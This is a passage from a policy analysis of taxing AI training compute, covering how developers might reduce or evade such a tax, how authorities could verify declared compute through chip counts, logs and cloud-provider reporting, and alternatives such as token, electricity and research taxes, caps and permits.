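The calculation leaves out the computation needed to serve users. Training on 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that developers often use far more because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Each token a model processes for a user takes about 2N operations, so the total for training and serving is 6ND + 2NU, where U is the number of tokens served. Sardana and colleagues calculate that a developer who plans a 13-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens would save 17 percent of its total computation by training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer instead. The incentive is even stronger if the model will make many attempts at each problem, according to *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026).

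A tax on training alone pushes developers toward larger models trained on less data. If the tax is ten times the cost of computing, each training operation costs the developer 11 times as much as before, while serving costs the same. The developer therefore designs the model as if it expected only an eleventh as many users. Suppose it wants the loss in the table and expects to serve 20 trillion tokens. The tax changes its cheapest choice from 43 billion parameters trained on 6.1 trillion tokens to 75 billion parameters trained on 2.5 trillion. Training then takes 29 percent less computing, but serving takes about 75 percent more. The developer can lower its tax this way from $15.7 million to $11.2 million without weakening the model, but no design with the same loss can bring the tax below $10.9 million.

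Developers could avoid more of the tax if rates varied by data type. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that developers short of ordinary text could double their effective supply by mixing in computer code, even for models tested only on ordinary language. If code were taxed at a tenth of the rate for prose, a developer could replace half its prose with code and cut its tax by 45 percent. The model would probably be about as good at language and better at programming.

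A convex tax can also lead developers to change a model's design. If the tax rises with the square of parameters but only in proportion to data, as Sammet and Wale's formula would allow, it no longer depends only on the product of the two. In the example, the developer would switch to 49 billion parameters and 4.8 trillion tokens, which would lower the tax from $10.9 million to $6.8 million but require 28 percent more computing. A government that wants a convex tax should apply the curve to the product.

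A minimum number of parameters is the easiest rule to exploit. If the law exempted models with fewer than 50 billion parameters, the developer could train one just under the limit on 4.6 trillion tokens. It would spend about $280,000 more on computing and avoid the whole $10.9 million. A threshold in operations prevents this because a developer can stay below it only by accepting a higher loss. The developer can limit that increase by giving up the long training that makes a model cheap to run.

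### Repeated passes over the same data

If a flat fee charges for each byte only once, the cheapest response is to reuse data. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters on 44 billion tokens four times over. Its loss was only 0.5 percent higher than that of the same model trained once on 178 billion different tokens. They estimate the value of repetition with this formula:

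Effective data = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))]

Here U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of passes after the first. Four passes over the same text are about as useful as one pass over 3.7 times as much new text, and sixteen passes are about as useful as one pass over 10.5 times as much. In the example, a developer could keep its 100-billion-parameter model and make four passes over 490 billion tokens. It would then pay $2.9 million instead of $10.9 million and use only 8 percent more computing.

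Later work finds that repeating data can harm a model as well as lose its value. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a penalty for overfitting, which happens when a model memorizes its training text instead of learning general patterns. The penalty grows with the number of passes and with the ratio of parameters to unique tokens. In one test with 500 million tokens, a model with 2.2 billion parameters and three passes did better than one with 950 million parameters and seven passes, using the same amount of computing. However, stronger weight decay, a standard technique that keeps parameters small, reduced the penalty by about 70 percent. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) adds that developers with more data can make more passes over it before repetition stops being useful, so repeating data to reduce the fee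 would work best for the largest companies.

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, calculate the best design for a fixed budget when each new piece of data has a price. One of their prices corresponds to about $250 per gigabyte at the cost of computing used here. At that price, the best dataset is 6.3 billion tokens instead of the 320 billion that would be best if data were free, the number of passes rises from 1 to 80, and the model shrinks from 5.2 billion parameters to 1.2 billion. The model shrinks partly because less money is left for computing and partly because of the risk of overfitting. The constants for overfitting are assumed, so the exact numbers mean little, but they show that a fee on new data alone can lead to smaller models, whereas a fee on every pass leads to larger ones.

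Reusing data to pay less is a way of avoiding a tax meant to slow AI, but a legitimate response to one meant to compensate writers.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A developer that owes tax on computing can reduce the tax by making a model sparser, which means leaving more of its parameters inactive for each token. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) found that sparser models reached a lower loss with the same amount of computing. The best designs had more parameters in total but fewer active ones, which left enough computing to train on more tokens. At the same loss, however, sparser models did worse on reading comprehension.

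Developers have good reasons to use mixture-of-experts models even without a tax. In *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), researchers at Tencent describe the design as the "consensus approach" and find that the best share of active parameters falls as models grow. Hardware limits how sparse developers can usefully make these models. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) found that, counting only operations, the best model was always the sparsest they considered, with 98.5 percent of its parameters inactive. On a real cluster of chips, such a model wastes time moving data between experts, and a less sparse one reached a lower loss in the same five days.

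A tax on operations would weaken the incentive to avoid designs that use chips inefficiently. Suppose a sparser design produces an equally good model with 20 percent fewer operations but occupies the chips for 50 percent longer. Without a tax, it costs 1.5 times as much as the ordinary design. If the tax on the ordinary design were ten times its computing cost, the sparser design would cost 1.5 + 8 = 9.5 units and the ordinary one 1 + 10 = 11, so the developer would choose the sparser design. A tax on chip-hours would not have this effect, because the sparser design uses more of them.

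Charging for all parameters, including inactive ones, would push developers back toward dense models, which need more computing to reach the same loss. This would slow developers a little, but only by penalizing one of many efficient techniques. Under a tax on operations, switching to sparser models would reduce the tax owed in the same way as any other efficiency gain, and the government's only general response would be to raise the rate.

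### Distillation

A tax on every operation would encourage a company to train one large model and distill its smaller products from it, instead of training each separately. This partly serves the tax's aim, because the company does less training overall and pays the full tax on its most capable model.

A company can reduce its tax by distilling a rival's model. It buys answers from that model (the teacher), trains its own model (the student) on them, and owes tax only for the student. Casper and colleagues would also count the computing used to produce anything a developer buys. Because the buyer of a closed model's answers usually doesn't know how many operations they took, they suggest estimating the number from the market price of computing. If the rival paid tax on training the teacher, it may recover some of that through its prices, but the student's developer will still pay far less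 than if it had trained a teacher itself.

### Training the parts separately

When Sammet and Wale published their proposal, a commenter called kpurens suggested that developers could also get around it by breaking a large model into components, training each one separately, and then combining them. Sammet and Wale asked whether anyone could realistically build a very advanced system this way. They thought a model had to be large during training to learn highly complex functions, and asked for evidence that the method worked.

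Splitting a model into smaller ones doesn't reduce the tax per unit of computing if the tax is proportional to parameters times data and has no allowance. A developer might replace its 100-billion-parameter model with ten models of 10 billion parameters each. If it trains each one on all the data, the ten bills add up to the original one. If each gets only a tenth of the data, the total tax falls by 90 percent, but so does the computing. By the scaling law, each smaller model would then have a loss of about 2.14 instead of 1.96. Combining the models would recover some of the difference, but the developer would pay less mostly because it did less training.

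If each model gets its own allowance, developers could reduce their tax by dividing the parameters among ten models, or by dividing a training run into ten stages if each stage is assessed separately. If the tax is based on the square of the computing used, splitting would reduce it even without an allowance.

There is less reason than in 2023 to doubt that developers could combine separately trained models into an advanced one. The simplest method is an ensemble, which averages the models' predictions. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) applies this to language models for developers who have plenty of computing but little data. An ensemble takes a lot of computing to run, because every member has to process every question. In 2024, researchers at Meta used a different method, Branch-Train-MiX. They made copies of a 7-billion-parameter language model, trained them separately on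 mathematics, code and encyclopedia articles, and merged them into a single mixture-of-experts model. But the copies all started from a model that Meta had already trained as a whole, so this doesn't show that developers can build an advanced model entirely from separately trained parts.

Sammet and Wale's rule on new models would count each of Meta's copies as a continuation of the original, but it would not cover ten parts that each started from random parameters. A single yearly allowance for each developer would cover both cases.

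## Could a tax authority check what a developer declares?

Redesigning a model to pay less tax is legal. A developer could also lie about the size of its training run, and the authority would need records to catch it. Sammet and Wale would require four kinds:

- A risk document for every project, stating the planned size of the model and amount of data. For an ordinary model, this could be a single file kept at the company or university. For a large one, it might resemble the paperwork for research on deadly viruses.
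- A tag on every model, giving the volume and type of all its training data, including data from earlier runs.
- Processor logs showing who ran which network and how much data went through the machines. Owners would keep the logs for at least a year, and deleting the logging function would count as serious tax evasion.
- A lab book describing the design, size and data of each experiment.

They also suggest an international body, perhaps under the United Nations, because they doubt that every country would apply the formula honestly.

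The developer writes the risk document, the tag and the lab book, so these records help an honest company work out its tax but prove little. The logs are better evidence, although they come from machines the developer may control. The logs also need to be kept for more than a year. If a company retrains a three-year-old model, its tax can depend on how much data the model has already used, and the logs that could prove that amount may be gone.

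### What an outsider can measure

Operations are the easiest quantity to check because chips can only work so fast. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips, according to Erben and colleagues, and each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Suppose an inspector counts the chips and finds that they ran for 80 days. The most they could have done is

16,384 × 10¹⁵ × 80 × 86,400 ≈ 1.13 × 10²⁶ operations

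At the usual utilization of 20 to 60 percent, the true figure would be between 2.3 × 10²⁵ and 6.8 × 10²⁵. The published estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ implies 34 percent, which is believable. If Meta had declared 10²⁵, the implied utilization would be 9 percent, and the inspector would ask why the company had used such expensive chips so little.

At $10 million per 10²⁴ operations, the tax on the published figure would be $380 million, and the plausible range would be about $230 million to $680 million. The authority can therefore detect only grossly false declarations by counting chips. It needs utilization logs to narrow the range.

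A tax authority can check the declared running time against the developer's electricity bills. Ten thousand chips of this kind draw about 10 megawatts, so Meta's would use roughly 31,000 megawatt-hours in 80 days. The authority can also check the developer's income tax return. Renting the chips for that long at $2 an hour each would cost about $63 million, which the developer would want to deduct from its profits. A company that reported only half its computing would have to give up half the deduction or explain the difference.

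An inspector who has the right model file can easily count its parameters. If the file is 810 gigabytes and each parameter takes two bytes, the model has 405 billion parameters. A developer might hand over a smaller model than the one it sells, so the inspector should give both models the same questions and compare the answers. The file doesn't show whether the model was smaller earlier in training, or how many parameters were active on average in a mixture-of-experts model.

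Data is the hardest part of a declaration to check. A finished model contains no record of how many tokens it was trained on. An inspector can measure a stored dataset, but can't tell whether the developer deleted part of it or how many times the model trained on the rest. The best independent check is to estimate the number of tokens from the number of operations used in training. For Llama 3.1 405B, dividing the plausible range of operations by six times the number of parameters gives between 9 trillion and 28 trillion tokens. That calculation can't separate new data from repeated data, or show whether the data was text or images.

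| Quantity | Independent evidence | What depends on the developer's records |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | chip numbers, electricity, rental invoices | exact utilization, and which work was training |
| Parameters | the stored model | earlier sizes and average active parameters |
| Data volume | a rough estimate from operations and parameters | unique data and number of passes |
| Data type | samples of the stored dataset | whether the dataset is complete |

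A compute tax is therefore the easiest to audit. The product formula requires a reliable data count as well as a parameter count. The most practical way to check the data count is to estimate the operations first. Erben and colleagues also prefer the hardware method for regulation.

The hardware method can't separate different jobs on a shared chip, so a developer that trained one model while serving another might need separate machines for taxable work. Logs are also bulky, and in a cluster of 100,000 chips some hardware fails about every half hour. Erben and colleagues would accept averages for the whole cluster. A tax authority could accept averages on the return too, but it should require the developer to keep the detailed logs for inspection.

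### Cloud providers as reporters

In a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, Erben and colleagues distinguish developers that understate a training run from those that don't declare it.

To catch understatement, they would compare estimates made by different methods and treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a violation. That tolerance is too wide for a tax, because a developer that declared a fifth of its operations would avoid 80 percent of a proportional tax, and the fivefold gap would not count as a violation. The comparison also fails if the developer falsifies all its figures consistently. They conclude that direct proof requires the authority, or a third party it trusts, to have access to the hardware.

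Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which already record chip types and hours for billing. These companies could send the authority a yearly statement for each large customer, as employers do for wages. The US Internal Revenue Service estimates that people fail to report about 1 percent of wages, which employers report and withhold tax from, but about 55 percent of income that nobody else reports.

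Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates billing records as usable now. They wouldn't cover a company's own machines, and a cloud provider that trains its own models would be reporting on itself. A developer could also divide its work among several providers. If each developer had one yearly allowance, the authority could add up the providers' statements, provided it could link the accounts to the same company. To make that link possible, providers would have to check who their customers are and who owns them, as banks do.

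Law is a bigger obstacle than technology. About 75 percent of data centers are outside Europe, so an EU authority would need cooperation from other governments or the power to demand records abroad. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary alternative, in which developers ask their cloud providers for records to prove compliance. A tax could encourage this by charging developers more if they lack such proof.

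### Finding undeclared runs

An authority could look for undeclared training by mapping large computing clusters. The 2023 US executive order required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 of the chips Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Meta's cluster had less than a fifth of that capacity, so a tax would need a much lower reporting threshold. Chip sellers could also report large sales.

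*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data center can be before it becomes hard to find. Satellites can usually spot a data center with about 10,000 chips by its cooling equipment. At 1,000 chips, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that many of the rest can be traced too, but that around a million might remain unaccounted for.

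A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips running at 40 percent utilization would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. The tax on that training would be $1.3 billion. But the cluster would need more than seven years to match GPT-6 Astra's training run, and a company that wanted to sell the resulting model would also have to explain where it came from.

Employees are another source of information. EU law already protects people who report violations of the AI Act. The US tax authority goes further and pays informants at least 15 percent of what it collects in large cases, which would be at least $57 million on a hidden tax bill of $380 million.

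### Inspecting the chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed an early monitoring system that would depend less on the developer's word. It has three parts:

- At random moments, software built into each AI chip records a fingerprint of the parameters in its memory. This is a short code calculated from the parameters, and it would almost certainly be different if any of them were different.
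- The developer keeps a transcript of its training, including the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors test whether that training would have produced the recorded fingerprints.
- Governments track chips from the factory onward so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

Inspectors would check only a random sample of chips. If a share q of all chips carries evidence of a forbidden run, the chance that n inspections all miss it is

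(1 − q)ⁿ

If each inspection has a 1 percent chance of finding the run, 230 inspections give a 90 percent chance of finding it. A run of 10²⁵ operations would use far less than 1 percent of the world's chips, so finding it would take more inspections. Shavit calculates that, with 10 million chips worldwide, catching it within a month would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021.

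The transcript would be especially useful for the product formula, because it could confirm the amount and type of data the developer used. But Shavit left several problems open. Inspectors would have to verify the transcript without seeing trade secrets or repeating the whole run. The chip's software cannot easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling. Many chips already in use also lack the necessary security features.

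This system is not yet available. Ansari cites an estimate that building meters into chips would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. Researchers have also looked for ways to monitor chips from outside. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster as evidence of what it did. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) measured the electric current of a single chip and detected all 188 periods of training hidden among declared work. But the method could fail without warning if the operator secretly trained a model while inspectors were recording what normal work looked like.

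### Charging a standard amount

When a developer's records are missing or not credible, the authority could charge a standard amount. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, call this a norm tax and cite Norway as a precedent. Norwegian oil companies can sell oil to their own affiliates at an artificially low price, so the government sets an official price and taxes them on that. Irwin and colleagues want to tax the tokens that AI companies sell in a similar way, using average figures for each type of model. They acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to calculate those averages.

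A norm tax on training would be simpler. The authority would multiply the number of chips by their running time, top speed and a standard utilization rate. At a standard rate of 40 percent, Meta would owe about $450 million for the cluster in the example. But if the chips had actually achieved 55 percent, the correct tax would be $620 million, and Meta would save $170 million by failing to produce its logs. The standard rate should therefore be near the top of the usual range. At 60 percent, Meta's norm tax would be $680 million, and most developers could lower their tax by producing reliable logs.

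The same method could deal with clusters that both train models and serve users. The authority could treat all their work as training unless the owner showed otherwise. That would be harsh on a university with poor records, so small clusters should be exempt.

If the authority didn't know which chips a developer had used, it would have to base the norm on the model itself. Erben and colleagues suggest spot checks that infer training compute from test scores. Basing the tax on those estimates would overcharge the most efficient developers, and the authority would have to update its figures constantly as algorithms improved.

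### Training in another country

A developer could also train its models in a country without the tax. The commenter kpurens raised this objection to Sammet and Wale's proposal, writing that a developer could use an Amazon server in a permissive country. The commenter compared the proposal to a global carbon tax, which has never caught on. Another commenter replied that computing should be easier to control than carbon because it is concentrated in data centers.

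Good evidence supports that reply. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, though this is probably an undercount. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues point out that governments can keep people from obtaining chips, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. This difference also makes a data tax easier to escape than a compute tax.

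However, a developer doesn't have to move a data center if it can rent one abroad. The US has had this problem with its limits on chip exports to China. In November 2026, the US export control agency, BIS (2026), announced a rule to stop companies from getting around the limits by renting computing in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide significant computing to companies headquartered in China, wherever the data centers are.

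A tax could likewise depend on where the developer is based instead of where its machines are. Otherwise, developers would have a strong incentive to train abroad. The tax on GPT-6 Astra would be $9.4 billion without an allowance, on a run that cost about $1 billion. Even if a foreign data center charged three times the normal price, OpenAI would save more than $7 billion by training there. But if the tax covered a company's training worldwide, the company might move its headquarters. Irwin and colleagues cite evidence that innovative firms tend to move to countries with lower taxes.

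### Taxing models when they enter a market

A country could instead charge for a model's training when the developer starts offering the model to customers there. The developer could not then avoid the charge by moving its training or headquarters abroad. The EU's AI Act already applies to companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based.

The EU also applies a carbon price to some imports without a worldwide agreement. Since 2026, its border levy has covered the emissions from making goods such as steel and cement. Importers can deduct a carbon price already paid abroad, and the EU uses default values when they lack verified figures. A levy on imported models could work the same way, with a credit for foreign training taxes and a norm tax for developers that refuse to open their records.

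If every country charged the full amount, though, a developer selling in 30 countries could owe the tax 30 times. Each country could instead charge only part of the tax, based on its share of the developer's sales. A country with 20 percent of GPT-6 Astra's sales would collect $1.9 billion. A small country acting alone would collect little and deter nobody, and the developer might decide not to sell there.

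Taxing market entry also leaves gaps. A company that used a powerful model only internally would owe nothing, although someone could still steal the model or the company could lose control of it. If a foreign developer published its model for free, there would be no sales to divide and perhaps nobody the authority could tax. Developers would also owe the tax only after training, too late to respond by training a smaller model.

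Countries that tax foreign developers may face retaliation. The US threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services, which fell mostly on American companies. Irwin and colleagues think a coalition would be harder to pressure than a single country. An international body could help its members agree on how to count operations and share credits, but it wouldn't need to run the tax. Without the US, such a coalition could tax access to its own markets but would struggle to inspect many of the largest clusters.

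### What developers already report

As of late 2026, the EU's AI Act comes closest to supplying the figures a tax authority would need. A developer must notify the Commission, with supporting information, within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach 10²⁵ operations. Developers of general-purpose models, including smaller ones, must also document their computing, training time and energy use, with some exceptions for open models.

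The *Model Documentation Form* is part of a voluntary code for complying with the Act. In the version for the EU's AI Office, developers report parameters, data, operations and energy to at least two significant figures. For Llama 3.1 405B, rounding to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations would make a $380 million tax bill uncertain by about $5 million either way. Developers need to report chip-days to only one significant figure, so Meta's 1.3 million in the example could appear as 1 million, which is too imprecise to check the operation count.

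A tax authority couldn't use these forms as things stand. Developers provide them only when the AI Office asks, for purposes under the AI Act, and the contents are confidential. National governments collect taxes, but national authorities receive a less precise version that gives the number of operations only to the nearest power of ten. The summary of training data that developers must publish is even vaguer. It can give the amount of text as one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. A tax law would therefore have to require its own return or allow the AI Office to share its figures.

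The US required companies to report very large training runs and computing clusters until President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order. Export rules still provide some information about who uses chips. A January 2026 rule, described in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, requires exporters seeking a license to list certain foreign customers who will use the chips remotely. These lists could help an authority find taxpayers, but they don't show how many operations anyone used for training. Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' own figures for training compute, without an independent technical way to verify them.

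## Would a tax on use, revenue or research, or a limit, do better than a tax on training?

A government could tax what AI companies sell instead of taxing training. Developers already count the tokens each customer uses for billing, so a tax official could start from those bills rather than from training logs.

### Taxing use

Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, which AI companies would pay as a percentage of the price they charge for tokens. At a rate of 10 percent, a company would owe 10 cents on $1 of tokens. The customer's country would collect the tax even if the model runs elsewhere, so countries without an AI industry would also get revenue from AI.

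Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing operations because they want to replace the taxes that workers pay. In their example, a model writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens, and the developer later produces the same tokens with half as many operations. A tax on operations would fall by half, although the model still replaces the same amount of human work. They expect a token tax to stay the same because the number of tokens is the same. But their tax is a percentage of the price, so it would also halve if competition forced the developer to halve its price. Only a tax of a fixed sum per token would stay the same.

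Token counts are also easier to falsify than they look. A company could report splitting a text into fewer tokens than it did, or leave out the hidden tokens that a model generates while it reasons. Irwin and colleagues concede that auditors can't yet check such counts without access to the model's inner workings, and that a tax on operations may be easier to audit. Companies that run downloaded models on their own machines don't buy tokens, so there is no bill to tax.

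Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in Brookings' *The Future of Tax Policy*, would tax the consumption of AI services rather than the capital that produces them. They follow a standard principle of public finance. A tax on ovens leads bakers to keep old ovens too long, so bread costs more to make. A tax on bread can raise the same money without that waste. On this view, a tax on training is like the tax on ovens because it falls on a step in producing AI services.

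Irwin and colleagues accept the principle and would exempt sales from one business to another. That leaves a large gap in a tax meant to make up for lost jobs. If a bank replaced its call center staff with an AI system, the tokens it bought would be exempt because the bank is a business. Representative Greg Casar, who has introduced a token tax in the US Congress, argues instead in *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (Casar, 2026) for a higher rate on AI that big corporations use than on AI that individuals use.

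The principle also assumes that the ovens harm nobody, and people who want to tax training mainly object to this assumption. If ovens sometimes burned down neighboring houses, a tax on bread would give bakers no reason to buy safer ovens. Mowshowitz's 2023 proposal was meant to make developers hesitate before the largest runs while everyone went on using small models. A token tax would instead charge for everyday use, and a company could train the largest model without owing anything until it sold access. If it kept the model for its own research, it might never owe anything.

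A tax on use might still slow training a little, because developers pay for new models partly out of revenue. But the largest runs grow fivefold a year, so if a 3 percent tax on revenue led developers to spend 3 percent less on computing, their runs would reach any given size only about a week later. A much higher rate would stop some runs, whether or not the models were dangerous. For example, a revenue tax of about 23 percent would eliminate the profit on a run that costs $100 million and would earn $130 million.

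Felipe Calero (2026), in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, similarly objects that the harm from misuse or loss of control comes mostly from how capable models are, and much less from how widely people use them. For unemployment, Calero would tax use at a rate that rises with the model's capability, on the assumption that weaker models help workers and stronger ones replace them. Calero admits that this assumption may be wrong and that capability is hard to measure. Free downloadable models also limit the rate, since customers will switch to them if the tax is too high.

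Could a government tax training and use together? Casar suggested in May 2026 that the tax measure the computing behind both, so that companies couldn't reduce it by manipulating token counts. This would have another advantage. A tax on training alone encourages developers to build larger models that cost more to run. If every operation bears the same tax, the developer's total cost becomes

(c + g) × (6ND + 2NU)

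where c is the cost of an operation, g the tax on it, N the number of parameters, D the training tokens and U the tokens served to users. The tax multiplies the whole cost by the same factor, so the cheapest design stays the same. The trouble is the rate. A tax of ten times the cost of computing may be reasonable for a few large runs, but Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would owe nearly $100 billion a quarter, far more than it earns.

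### Taxing electricity and data centers

Electricity is easier to measure than tokens or operations, because every data center has a meter. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an excise tax on the energy data centers use. Representative Andrea Salinas has introduced a bill that would charge data centers with more than one megawatt of capacity one cent per kilowatt-hour. Salinas expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*.

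A tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour would cover training but raise little from it. The cluster that trained Llama 3.1 405B would have used about 31 million kilowatt-hours in 80 days, so the tax would be $310,000, compared with $380 million at the compute rate of $10 million per 10²⁴ operations. To collect as much, the government would have to charge about $12 per kilowatt-hour, roughly a hundred times the price of electricity. That rate would also apply to every email service and hospital database in a large data center, because the meter doesn't show what the electricity was for. A flat fee per byte has the same problem.

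Senator Ron Wyden would tax the revenue of data center operators instead. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) describes a low single-digit percentage tax on gross receipts, meaning sales before costs are deducted. A company that trains models in its own data center makes no sale, so for the largest operators, officials would also calculate the cost of running the data center, including part of the cost of the buildings and machines, plus a profit margin. They would tax this figure instead if it was higher than actual receipts.

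That rule would reach training a company does in-house, which a token tax can't, but it would raise little money. If GPT-6 Astra's run cost $1 billion and officials added a 10 percent margin, a 3 percent tax would come to $33 million. Wyden's staff have decided to tax data centers in space, but they haven't settled how to treat foreign data centers that serve American customers.

### Taxing research

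All of these taxes treat a final training run as an ordinary business cost. Calero would tax much more than the final run, because that run is only a small part of a developer's research computing. Denain and Wu estimated its share at about a tenth for OpenAI. If that share is typical, a tax on final runs leaves out most of the experiments in which researchers improve their algorithms.

Calero's plan has three parts:

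- A yearly cap on the research computing of each company.
- A tax on research computing below the cap, at a rate that rises as the company approaches it. Small developers would pay nothing.
- A separate limit on the size of any single training run.

For example, a tax could exempt the first 2 × 10²⁷ operations a year. The next 3 × 10²⁷ would be taxed at $1 billion per 10²⁷, which is about what the computing itself costs. Beyond that, the rate would be $5 billion per 10²⁷, up to a cap of 10²⁸.

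| Research computing in a year (operations) | Cost of computing | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁷ | $2 billion | $0 |
| 4 × 10²⁷ | $4 billion | $2 billion |
| 8 × 10²⁷ | $8 billion | $18 billion |
| 10²⁸ | $10 billion | $28 billion |

A company that doubles its research from 4 × 10²⁷ to 8 × 10²⁷ operations would pay nine times as much tax. Without the limit on single runs, a company could stop its experiments and use all 10²⁸ operations to train one model, in a run more than ten times as large as GPT-6 Astra's.

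A tax on all research computing avoids some awkward questions, such as whether a failed experiment was part of a training run, since Calero would count failed runs too. But it would still miss the small experiments behind many of the innovations in Barnett's catalog. Calero also raises the problem that limits on each company hold back the leaders while others catch up, partly by reading published research. A company could also split itself in two to get a second limit, unless the law counted related companies as one.

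The hardest part is deciding what research is. Calero would count any computing that the company controls and that benefits its research in some way. Read literally, this definition includes serving customers if the company later trains on their conversations. An authority could subtract the computing that serves customers from the total, but a dishonest company would then relabel research as customer service. Disguising one enormous training run would be harder, which is another reason for the separate limit.

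Dean and Larsen (2026) address this problem for a different purpose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They want companies to shift computing away from making models more capable and to publish figures that prove it. In their example, capability work falls from 66 percent of a company's computing to 20 percent. Companies would log each job's chip-hours, user, model and data. Dean and Larsen conclude that the basic version wouldn't withstand deliberate cheating, but that additional checks could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all the company's computing, a company that declared 20 percent could really be using 26 percent, which would hide almost a quarter of its taxable research.

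For now, a tax on training alone is easier to enforce, though it misses most of the research. A tax on research would be better if governments had logs like these and could trust them.

### A cap or a tax?

Calero uses both a cap and a tax because they suit different kinds of harm. If harm grows smoothly with computing, a tax works well. Companies give up the work they value least and continue the rest, and the government gets money it can spend on preparing for the risks. If harm jumps at some level of computing, a cap is safer. A government that wants to prevent training runs above 10²⁷ operations can forbid them, but to stop them with a tax it would have to know how much each developer would pay to go ahead.

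With a tax, companies know what more computing will cost them, but the government doesn't know how much they will use. A cap removes that uncertainty, but it may do far more economic damage than the government intended. A tax also weakens over time, because better algorithms make each operation worth more to the developer. Calero sees this partly as an advantage, since it relieves pressure that might otherwise build up under a cap.

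Calero would use caps against catastrophes because either a catastrophe happens or it doesn't. But a sudden jump in harm favors a cap only if the government knows roughly what size of training run would cause it. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a run will cause $10 trillion of damage if it reaches some unknown size between 10²⁷ and 1.1 × 10²⁸ operations. Each further 10²⁷ operations then adds a 0.1 percent chance of disaster, or $10 billion in expected harm. Expected harm therefore rises smoothly, and a tax of $10 million per 10²⁴ operations would match it exactly. If the overall chance were 50 percent instead, the tax would have to be $500 billion per 10²⁷ operations. No company could pay that, so a cap would have the same effect.

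Supporters of caps and supporters of taxes disagree largely about how likely disaster is. People who think the risk is small but real have good reason to prefer a tax. If they expected the next few models to be catastrophic, relying on a tax would be reckless, because companies could pay it and train the models anyway.

Chips and algorithms keep improving during a short ban on training, so developers can afford a larger run when it ends. If the largest run they can afford grows fivefold a year, the first run after a six-month pause could be about 2.2 times as large as the last one before it. Calero argues that a pause is wasted if it ends before AI reaches the level at which safety work is most productive, and prefers a cap that rises slowly through that period. However, that level is hard to recognize even when AI has reached it.

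### Permits and licenses

Under a system of tradable permits, the government caps the total number of computing operations and issues permits for them, and companies that need more buy from companies that need fewer. Several governments control carbon emissions this way. A 2026 cap-and-trade proposal for AI is meant to reward efficient computing, reduce emissions and help universities and small companies, but not to prevent dangerous training runs.

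Permit trading works for carbon because a ton does the same damage wherever a factory emits it. Calero doubts that this holds for AI. If 100 companies each have permits for 10²⁵ operations, they can train 100 modest models. If one company buys all the permits, it can train a single model with 10²⁷ operations, which is larger than GPT-6 Astra. Trading would then allow the kind of run that the cap was supposed to prevent. Permits would need a limit on single runs as well, and that limit would provide most of the safety benefit.

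A license differs from all of these because the government can refuse it to a company with plenty of money. It can also require precautions, such as protecting the finished model from theft. Under a tax, a developer with poor security pays the same as a careful one and can go ahead once it has paid. Calero points out that strict licensing can also work as a cap if no company can meet the conditions for the largest runs.

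However, officials would have to judge whether a model will be safe before anyone has trained it. Calero suggests a compromise in which a company gets a higher research cap if regulators approve its safety case, a structured argument that it can manage the risks of faster progress. That would give companies a financial reason to do safety research, but it would also pressure officials to approve weak arguments, because each approval could be worth billions.

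### Taxing measured harm

Instead of using size as a proxy for harm, Avi-Yonah has proposed linking the tax to indices of measured harm, so that the rate would rise if AI did more damage. The target is narrower than AI in general, as Avi-Yonah's lecture text, published by Marquette Law School in 2025, distinguishes "autonomous AI" from machines that merely do tasks we associate with human intelligence.

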